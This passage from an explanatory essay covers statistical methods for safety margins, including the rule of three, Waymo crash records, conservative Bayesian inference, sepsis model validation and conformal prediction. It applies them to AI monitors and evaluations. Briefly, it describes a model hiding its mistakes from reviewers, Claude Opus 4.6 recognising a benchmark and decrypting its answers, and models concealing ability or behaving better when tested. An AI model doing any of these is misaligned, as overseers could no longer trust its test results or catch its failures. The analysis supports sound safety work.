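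Practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 of whom viewed these methods negatively and one positively.

### Objections before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods went wrong by judging an argument's logic and its strength at the same time. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, separates the two. Assessors first check that the argument is valid, meaning that each claim follows from the claims beneath it, and that the evidence is good enough. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and calculate confidence only after they have answered each one or accepted it as a small remaining risk.

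On this approach, assessors would stop before calculating an average if the evidence about any one hazard were very poor. They would also reject a hazard list in which they had 0.1% confidence. If they continued anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would multiply 90% by 0.1% and give the sensible result of almost no confidence in safety.

The reply works well against extreme examples and less well against moderate ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their new ones, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. If assessors accept one claim as true at 80% confidence and 19 others at 99%, the average confidence is 98%, but the chance that all 20 claims are true is only about 66% if the claims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby also illustrate their formulas with invented numbers, so they have not met the demand for evidence that calculated confidence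 predicts anything.

However, they make only modest claims for the results and recommend using them to compare arguments and decide where more work would help most. Slides from NCC Group (2024), where Bloomfield's consultancy Adelard is based, say the purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict".

Assurance 2.0 also requires assessors to ask how much the evidence adds to what they already believed. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are about 98.5% confident that a program is correct before testing it and 99.5% confident after it passes. Most of that confidence preceded the test, which a faulty program would have passed a third of the time. A developer who already believes that its model is harmless could likewise read too much into a weak test.

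A defeater is a doubt about whether a claim is true, whether its evidence is good, or whether that evidence supports the claim. In the shutdown example, the company's drill went well, but managers might hesitate to switch off a profitable product in a real emergency. Until someone resolves this doubt, Assurance 2.0 treats the shutdown claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, whatever their calculated probabilities.

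People are bad at finding the flaws in their own arguments, so Barrett and colleagues want critics assigned to look for them, first from outside the team and then from outside the company. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence partly cancel out. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that developers should record why they dismissed a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. This would make it harder for a company to dismiss an inconvenient objection without good reason, provided that the reviewers have enough access to the model to judge the company's answer.

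Some doubts will remain, and someone has to decide whether they are small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a code-checking program's minor warnings, of which ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. This judgement is much harder for AI. In the shutdown example, the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can predict what new kinds of attack will look like. If monitoring might miss some of them, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess how likely those attacks are and how much harm they would do. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer could not assess this in the first place. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, though the developer would then need evidence that the resilience is good enough for attacks nobody has seen.

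## How much does a record of safe operation prove?

If a system has worked n times without failing, its chance of failing on each use is probably below about 3 ÷ n. Three thousand uses without a failure can support a claim that the system fails less than about once in a thousand uses, but no practical amount of testing can show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A record without failures is weaker evidence if the system or its use has changed, or if nobody would have noticed a failure.

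### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same failure probability, p, every time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the value that would make the record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

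p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, testers need about 3 million uses without a failure to show that a system fails at most once in a million uses. The usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is at most one per billion hours. Showing that a system meets it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

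The 3 becomes 4.6 if testers want 99% confidence instead of 95%. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

The 95% means that a system with a failure probability of 3 ÷ n would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on earlier evidence about the system. Someone who had good reason to think the system dangerous should still have doubts after seeing the record, while someone who had good reason to think it safe can be more than 95% confident.

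A widely used chatbot can receive 3 million requests very quickly, but they only add to a record of safe operation once someone has judged whether each response was a failure. If this takes a minute per response, judging all 3 million takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes the same point about conventional programs, where checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

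### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered a flight control system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years before they could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and they thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

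Developers normally fix the faults they find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether tracking the resulting improvement could help reach the target sooner. In one program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

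The search for faults slows down because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

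Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

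Testing can reveal this problem but can't rule it out. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, testers would probably never see two versions fail together. They might then assume that the failures were independent and conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it really was. A developer that uses one language model to check another could make the same mistake if the two had similar training.

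Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that are rarely needed and quick to test, because testers can cover many years of use in a short time. For a program that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might qualify if its test inputs were realistic, but a chatbot would not, because it is always in use.

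Very reliable software may be possible, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that its makers would not know they had succeeded until the product had been in use for a very long time. Similarly, the aviation certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. British nuclear guidance of the time instead told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support that figure, so people can check it.

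### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best safety record of any AI system that could easily kill someone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were no worse than human drivers, who were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

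Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost reached the first of these distances. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
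| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The result for injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap. Errors in the comparison might explain some of it, but probably not most. For example, Waymo raised the human figure because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

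Outside researchers have also found large reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Of the four cities studied, only Austin had a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, but the two analyses count different kinds of crash and cover different years, so it is hard to tell whether the cars improved.

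The record can't yet show much about deaths. Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it reports fatal crashes only in a combined category with those that cause serious injury. Its percentages imply about three crashes in that category, compared with an expected 58. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper limit is about 11 fatal crashes per billion miles, roughly the national rate for human drivers. If all three were fatal, it is about 29. The cars may well be much better than people at avoiding deaths, as they are at avoiding serious injuries, but the count of deaths alone would not prove it. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles also assumed no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million.

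Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too few miles to compare. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

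These incidents are consistent with the low crash rate, because an average can hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past an active construction closure. A record of 271 million miles would include only about 27,000 such miles. Even if the cars had handled all of them perfectly, by the rule of three the true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as one every 9,000 miles. Crash statistics would also miss a car that drove into a closure and avoided hitting a worker only by luck.

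The cars' failures are also not independent, because three cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same cones, while three human drivers probably would not. A million miles driven by a thousand identical cars on the same few roads can therefore be weaker evidence than a million miles on many different roads.

The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on May 18, and the company had taken corrective steps, but the incursions continued, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). When a fault appears only in rare situations, engineers need many more of those situations to find out whether a fix worked.

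### What prior beliefs add

The rule of three uses only the record, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for how reliable the system might be, and update it as results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who starts with no useful knowledge at all. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is:

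t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance of doubling a record of failure-free operation is therefore always 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 1 in 1,000. For an engineer to conclude from such a short test that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, they must have more or less believed that before the test.

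A strong prior can thus largely determine the conclusion, which is dangerous if the engineer is overconfident. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit this danger. Engineers state only a belief they can defend, such as 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. They then use the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues gave this kind of reasoning a formal basis in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

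Before any testing, the worst case is that the remaining 1% of probability belongs to a system that always fails, so the engineers can promise only that the chance of failure is no more than about 1 in 100. A clean record rules out such extreme cases, because a system that always fails would have failed on its first use. After 1,000 clean uses, the worst remaining case is a system that fails about once in 1,000 uses, which is often enough to matter but rare enough that the test might not have revealed it. The table shows the worst-case chance of failure on the next use.

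| Confidence that the system fails at most once in 100,000 uses | Worst case before testing | Worst case after 1,000 clean uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 3,500 |

With the same 1,000 uses, the rule of three gives only 1 in 333. The prior therefore helps a great deal, but it has to match the engineers' past accuracy. If they claim 99% confidence when their record justifies only 50%, they will underestimate the worst case by a factor of about 20.

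Bloomfield and Rushby use the method to explain how new aircraft software can enter service without 100,000 years of testing. If engineers are 95% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 10n without one is at least about 96%, compared with 9% for the observer with no knowledge. The 96% depends mostly on the engineers' initial confidence. If they had been only 50% confident, it would be about 60%.

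The tenfold gain lets engineers build up a record in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Only a few aircraft use the software in the first year, so engineers may need confidence in just 100,000 hours of operation, which 10,000 hours of testing can provide. Each year's operation then supports confidence in the next year's larger fleet.

AI developers will find it hard to use this shortcut. In aviation, the 95% confidence comes from understanding the software in detail, and Bloomfield and Rushby think systems based on machine learning may not qualify because nobody understands them that well. It would also be strange to claim 95% confidence that a large language model has no faults when users keep finding new ones. A developer could still defend a weaker belief, such as that a model meets some modest level of reliability, but the method would then give a weaker result. Some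 of the method's results are so cautious that *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis from City, University of London, proposes ways to relax them, though the caution seems appropriate for AI.

### Predicting rare behaviour in language models

Researchers can sometimes learn about failures that have not happened yet. A language model chooses its words at random, using probabilities it calculates, so a tester can often measure how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one. Car testers would have to measure near misses to get similar information.

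In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used a small test to predict how a model will behave after release, when it receives far more requests. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a particular harmful response. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest one grew in a regular way as they added requests, so they extended the trend to larger numbers of requests. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

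Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a particular harmful response. Among 1,000 requests the highest chance is 1 in a million, and among 10,000 it is 1 in 100,000. If the trend continues, the most dangerous of 10 million requests will produce the response about once in 100 attempts. A tester who only counted harmful responses to those 10,000 requests would probably have seen none and could not have predicted this.

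Jones and colleagues report that when they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is only limited support for a tenfold safety margin, since about one forecast in seven was off by more than a factor of ten, though such forecasts are better than none. A popular model may also receive millions of times as many requests as its developer tested, while the forecasts covered increases of up to about a thousandfold. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here too, since nobody can check whether a trend continues where testing is impractical.

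The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers. They would be misleading if the test set were unrepresentative, or if an attacker searched for a phrasing that triggers the harmful behaviour rather than drawing requests at random. Testers also have to specify that behaviour in advance.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton chose inputs that were more likely to produce a rare output, then corrected their estimate for that choice. This worked better than counting random samples, but they tested it only on small models and on outputs of a single token, which is a word or part of a word. It is unclear how well the method would work for something as complicated as a large model deciding to deceive its user.

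### Does the record carry over to a new version?

AI developers replace their models so quickly that most of the evidence about a new one comes from its predecessors. That evidence is worth something, but it is hard to say how much. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no good way to measure how similar two programs are, or to decide how a given difference should change their expectations.

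A developer might argue that its methods have always produced safe models. If every new model has the same unknown chance of being safe enough, and the developer starts with no opinion about that chance, then after n successes in a row the probability that the next model is also safe enough is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After eight safe models, the formula still gives a 10% chance that the ninth will miss its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this formula optimistic, because a new product is likely to differ from earlier ones in some way that matters.

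A system's safety record does not always give a cautious estimate for its replacement, even if the replacement is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues showed this in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a version thought to be better. Even if engineers are certain that the new version is more reliable, using their beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can make their estimate too optimistic after they test it.

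For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that the old version fails once in a million uses, but there is a 10% chance that it has a serious fault and fails once in 100. The new version is certainly no worse. If the fault exists, the new version still has it, but fails only once in 1,000 uses.

The engineers then run the new version 1,000 times without a failure. If they assume that a faulty version would fail once in 100 uses, the test practically rules out the fault, and they estimate about one failure in a million uses. But because of the improvement, a faulty version now fails only once in 1,000 uses, which makes the fault harder to find. Such a version has a 37% chance of passing the test, so the correct estimate is about 40 failures in a million uses.

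A test that would have exposed an AI model's problems could easily miss those of a newer version. Suppose developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the new version refuses almost all of them. The remaining failures may occur only with unusual phrasing or in a very long conversation, which the test may not include.

An old safety record stays more informative when design changes are small, as in aviation, but Littlewood and Strigini trust this only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Retraining a neural network can change millions or billions of its internal numbers at once, and nobody can identify a part that is certain to behave as before. A model may improve on average and still get worse at something its developer did not test.

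Conventional software with a good record can also fail after an update. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until January 15, 1990, when much of AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours. The cause was a programming error in an update that AT&T had installed a few weeks earlier.

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. Waymo explains that dividing the miles between releases would leave too little data for each, and that researchers commonly pool data this way in studies of car safety features. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's overall effect on road safety, but using it to judge the latest release assumes that the earlier ones are a good guide. If the latest release had driven 10 million miles without a death, its own record would only show that it causes fewer than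 about 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than 25 times the human rate.

A safety record can lose its value when software is put to a new use, even if the software itself hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. A language model that has safely answered billions of questions has very little record as an agent that can send emails and run code. A mistake that is harmless in a chat window may be damaging when the model has access to a company's servers.

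### Failures that nobody notices

The rule of three also assumes that someone notices every failure. Suppose people notice only a fraction d of failures, and that each failure has the same chance of being noticed. A use then leads to a noticed failure with probability p × d. If nobody has noticed a failure in n uses, the rule applies to that product:

p × d ≤ 3 ÷ n, so p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × d)

A record of 3 million uses without a known failure normally puts an upper limit of 1 in a million on the failure rate. If people would have noticed only one failure in ten, the limit rises to 1 in 100,000.

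For AI models, d can be very small. A developer might log 300 million conversations, have reviewers read 1% of them, and find that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful ones, which makes d 0.008. If the reviewers find nothing, the limit is about 1 in 800,000. It would be 1 in 100 million if every harmful conversation were detected. If the developer keeps no logs and has no other way to learn of failures, d is zero and the formula gives no limit, however many people have used the model. Monitoring gaps have occurred with some of Anthropic's filters and logs.

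Some failures are also slow to appear. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the developer may not find out for months, or ever. A model released eight weeks ago can have a perfect record on such harms because they take longer than eight weeks to discover.

Developers can estimate d by planting failures in the logs. If they insert 200 harmful conversations and the reviewers find 100, d is about 0.5. A prudent estimate would be slightly lower, about 0.44, to allow for chance. The estimate is too high if the planted conversations are easier to recognise than real ones, which is likely, because their writers can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

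A single value of d can also be misleading when some failures are much easier to notice than others. Users complain when a model is rude or gives an obviously wrong answer, but not when it helps them do something illegal. A model that deliberately hid its mistakes would make the worst failures the hardest to find. A safety margin for a particular harm depends on the d for that harm, which may be far lower than the average.

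## How can weak data make a margin look larger than it is?

If a detector catches 18 of 20 known cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be three times the 10% measured in the test. Testing it on more cases reduces this uncertainty, but does not help if the test cases are unlike the cases it will be used on, or if their labels are wrong. A large test can then be more misleading than a small one, because it gives a narrow range around the wrong number.

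### Too few failures to learn from

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 20 known attempts to misuse a model, and it catches 18 of them, which suggests a miss rate of 10%. A monitor that misses 30% of attempts would still catch at least 18 out of 20 about 3.5% of the time. Statisticians calculate a 95% interval by excluding miss rates that would make a result at least this good, or at least this bad, less than 2.5% likely. Here the interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the monitor could be catching anywhere from 68% to 99% of attempts.

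| Cases caught | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval for the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 90 of 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 180 of 200 | 10% | 6% to 15% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 10% | 8% to 12% |

If the highest acceptable miss rate is 20%, the developer can claim a twofold margin in every row. But with 20 cases, the monitor's true miss rate may be over the limit, and it takes about 100 cases to rule that out. Even if the monitor had caught all 20, its miss rate could still be around 15%, by the rule of three.

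These intervals assume that the cases are unrelated. If the 20 attempts came from five attackers who each tried four versions of the same trick, they might provide little more evidence than five unrelated attempts.

Choosing between monitors adds another error. Suppose a developer tests ten monitors on the same 20 cases, and each has a true miss rate of 20%. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will catch 18 or more. The developer will then pick the monitor with the best score and report a miss rate of 10% or less, which is at most half the true rate. The developer can correct this error by testing the chosen monitor on cases that played no part in the choice. But known cases of serious misuse are scarce, and setting some aside for a final test leaves fewer for building the monitor.

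### Estimating disasters from a record without any

When the data contain no disasters, any estimate of how often they happen has to come from assumptions. For example, three analysts might each assess a system that has worked 1,000 times without a disaster. The first divides disasters by uses and gets zero. The second starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely and gets about 1 in 1,000. The third treats experience with similar systems as equivalent to a record of one disaster in a million uses and gets about 1 in a million. The last two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, although the analysts have the same data.

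Assumptions of this kind are harder to see in a machine-learning model. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) describe a program that reads handwritten zip codes. It has to divide its confidence among the ten digits, even if the image shows a squashed bug. Developers can't just add a "none of the above" option, because they don't have examples of everything that might belong there. Similarly, a model trained only on data from normal operation may classify the start of a disaster as one of the normal conditions in that data. Its confidence score may be 99.9%, but developers usually train such models to give the right answer, not accurate probabilities.

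Developers can train a model to be uncertain about a second set of unfamiliar examples, or train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Rudner and Toner say that both methods can work well in tests, but neither is guaranteed to work. The first method covers only the kinds of unfamiliarity that developers thought of, and with the second, all the models may give the same wrong answer. Developers could also add simulated disasters to the training data. The estimates would then depend on the simulation's assumptions, though other people could examine those.

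### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and it is a well-documented example of one that did worse in new places.

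Researchers often judge models that flag patients with a condition by their AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model scored 0.63 when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 would have missed about 40% at the same rate of false alarms.

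Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined results from outside tests of this and other Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration of patients | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
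| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model performed about as well as Epic had reported, so a developer's figures are not always too high. But none of the five models did better on average than reported, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The sepsis results also show why a large sample is not enough. In one study of nine hospitals, nearly 234,000 admissions at one hospital gave a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.55, while about 173,000 at another gave 0.71 to 0.72. Neither of these very narrow intervals would have predicted the result at the other hospital, because an interval based on sample size covers only chance variation among similar patients.

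Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems and got AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 there. Epic had changed the model's design, and each health system had also tuned it on its own past patients, so it is unclear how much the tuning helped.

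Even the improved model needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60%.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed reduces the share caught to about 42%. A hospital that calculated a safety margin from the published figure would overlook these patients, for whom the model gives no usable warning.

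External validation, meaning tests by outsiders on new data, can reveal all these problems. But it only shows how a model performed at one place over one period. Patients and treatments change, and doctors may change their behaviour in response to the alerts, so hospitals have to keep checking the model's performance.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Hospitals usually find out how wrong a model was only after they start using it. Conformal prediction aims to give a guarantee in advance. It turns a model's single answer into a range or set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of containing the truth. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although the ranges will then be wide.

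Suppose a model forecasts each day's highest temperature. A forecaster records how far off the model was on 99 days it did not train on, called calibration cases. The 90th smallest error is 3 degrees, so the forecaster gives every later forecast a range of 3 degrees on either side.

The guarantee requires the new day to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that shuffling all 100 days would not change any of the probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true temperature. In general, with n calibration cases and an acceptable miss rate of α, the forecaster uses the error whose rank is:

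(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The range then contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not require a bell curve, which is a big advantage over the usual calculation of a margin.

Conformal prediction still needs data. If the acceptable miss rate is 1 in 1,000, the formula requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, and the only range with a guarantee is one that includes every possible answer. A miss rate of 1 in a million would require at least 999,999 cases.

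The guarantee also applies only on average across all cases. Suppose 5% of cases are dangerous and the rest are routine. If the ranges contain the truth in 94% of routine cases but only 14% of dangerous ones, the overall rate is still 90%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that a change in the mix of cases is enough to break the guarantee. If half of the cases became dangerous, the overall rate in this example would fall to 54%, even though the model did no worse on either kind.

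Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the coronavirus pandemic as a severe test of prediction sets. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting a customer's payment terms, on data from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated the prediction sets on data from the next six months, aiming for them to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and tested them on later data. On one task, the sets still contained the right answer 99.9% of the time. On four tasks, the rate fell to between 73% and 87%, and on the other three it was 22%, 14% and 12%.

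Each task had more than 35,000 calibration cases, so small samples can't explain the drop in coverage. In a similar test on data from before the pandemic, coverage fell much less. On the worst tasks, the sets also became smaller as they became less accurate, so anyone who took a small set as a sign of confidence would have been misled.

Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks but did not identify which models would fail. Lee had more success by measuring how much each model relied on a single piece of information. Two of the three worst models relied mainly on document numbers, and almost all the document numbers in the later data were new. This warning sign worked less well for neural networks, the type of model behind modern chatbots.

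Adaptive methods widen the sets as errors come in. On the three worst tasks, one such method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points. But on one of those tasks, the typical set then included about three quarters or more of the 459 possible answers, which reflects the uncertainty but isn't very helpful. Adaptation also requires someone to find out the right answers soon afterwards, and a system can learn from a catastrophe only after the harm has happened.

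Other methods are designed to allow for the shift in advance. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calculates a minimum coverage that holds if the shift is no larger than a stated limit. In experiments on images, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets. That is acceptable for a safety margin, but somebody still has to decide how large the shift could be, and an overconfident person will set the limit too low.

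A developer could use conformal prediction to forecast how much testers will underestimate the next AI model's capabilities, with past underestimates as calibration cases. But the method assumes that past cases are exchangeable with the next one, and they are not, because each model tends to be more capable than the last. Rudner and Toner point out that the method's assumptions fail in all of their examples of situations where models are prone to mistakes. Conformal prediction is therefore most useful in routine cases, where a safety margin matters least.

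### When the test measures the wrong thing

Faults in the test itself can also make a margin wrong. The direction of the error depends on whether a low score looks safe, as in a test of a dangerous ability, or a high score does, as in a test of safe behaviour.

| Fault | Margin from a test of dangerous ability | Margin from a test of safe behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random mistakes in the labels or answer key | Usually too large for a capable model | Usually too small for a well-behaved model |
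| Answers leaked to the model | Too small | Too large |
| Test too easy to separate the best models | Too large | Too large |
| Model recognises the test | Too large if it hides its ability, too small if it cheats | Too large if it behaves better than usual, too small if it thinks nothing is real |

Label mistakes are more dangerous when they are not random. Karandeep Singh, who helped test Epic's first sepsis model, says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when doctors started to act. He does not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considers its definition of sepsis imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from the labels rather than from differences between hospitals.

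Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors recognise 70 of them. A model flags 60 of those 70, but only 5 of the 30 that the doctors missed. Testing the model against the doctors' diagnoses means treating the 30 unrecognised patients as healthy, so the model appears to miss 14% of cases (10 of 70) when it actually misses 35% (35 of 100).

Better definitions help, but they may still leave out cases that nobody recognised. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria for sepsis in their 2026 study, but these still counted only patients for whom doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Expert reviewers could also check other patients' records, but they would have little evidence if nobody had ordered the relevant tests. An AI developer has the same problem when its reviewers and its automated monitor both miss a new kind of misuse.

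### Leaked answers and tests that are too easy

Benchmark answers can reach a model through its training data or during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public code discussions, where a model could find them by searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

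If a model can solve half of a test's questions and has seen the answers to a fifth of them, it will score about 60% instead of 50%. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the inflated score makes the developer more cautious than necessary. A leak is worse when the test measures safe behaviour, because the model may have learned the approved response to a particular scenario without behaving the same way elsewhere.

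Fresh, private questions fix most of this, but testers have to replace them if they leak. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it harder to compare a model with its predecessors. Testers then have less data for setting a buffer based on how fast scores rose in the past.

New questions also have to be hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may well be right, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

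By September, METR's evidence was even less direct. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 primarily from background trends and what Anthropic had told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with only a few of its own tests. The 212 benchmarks are little help if the model scores near the maximum on most of them. Harder tests would help, but models may improve faster than testers can write them.

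### Models that recognise a test

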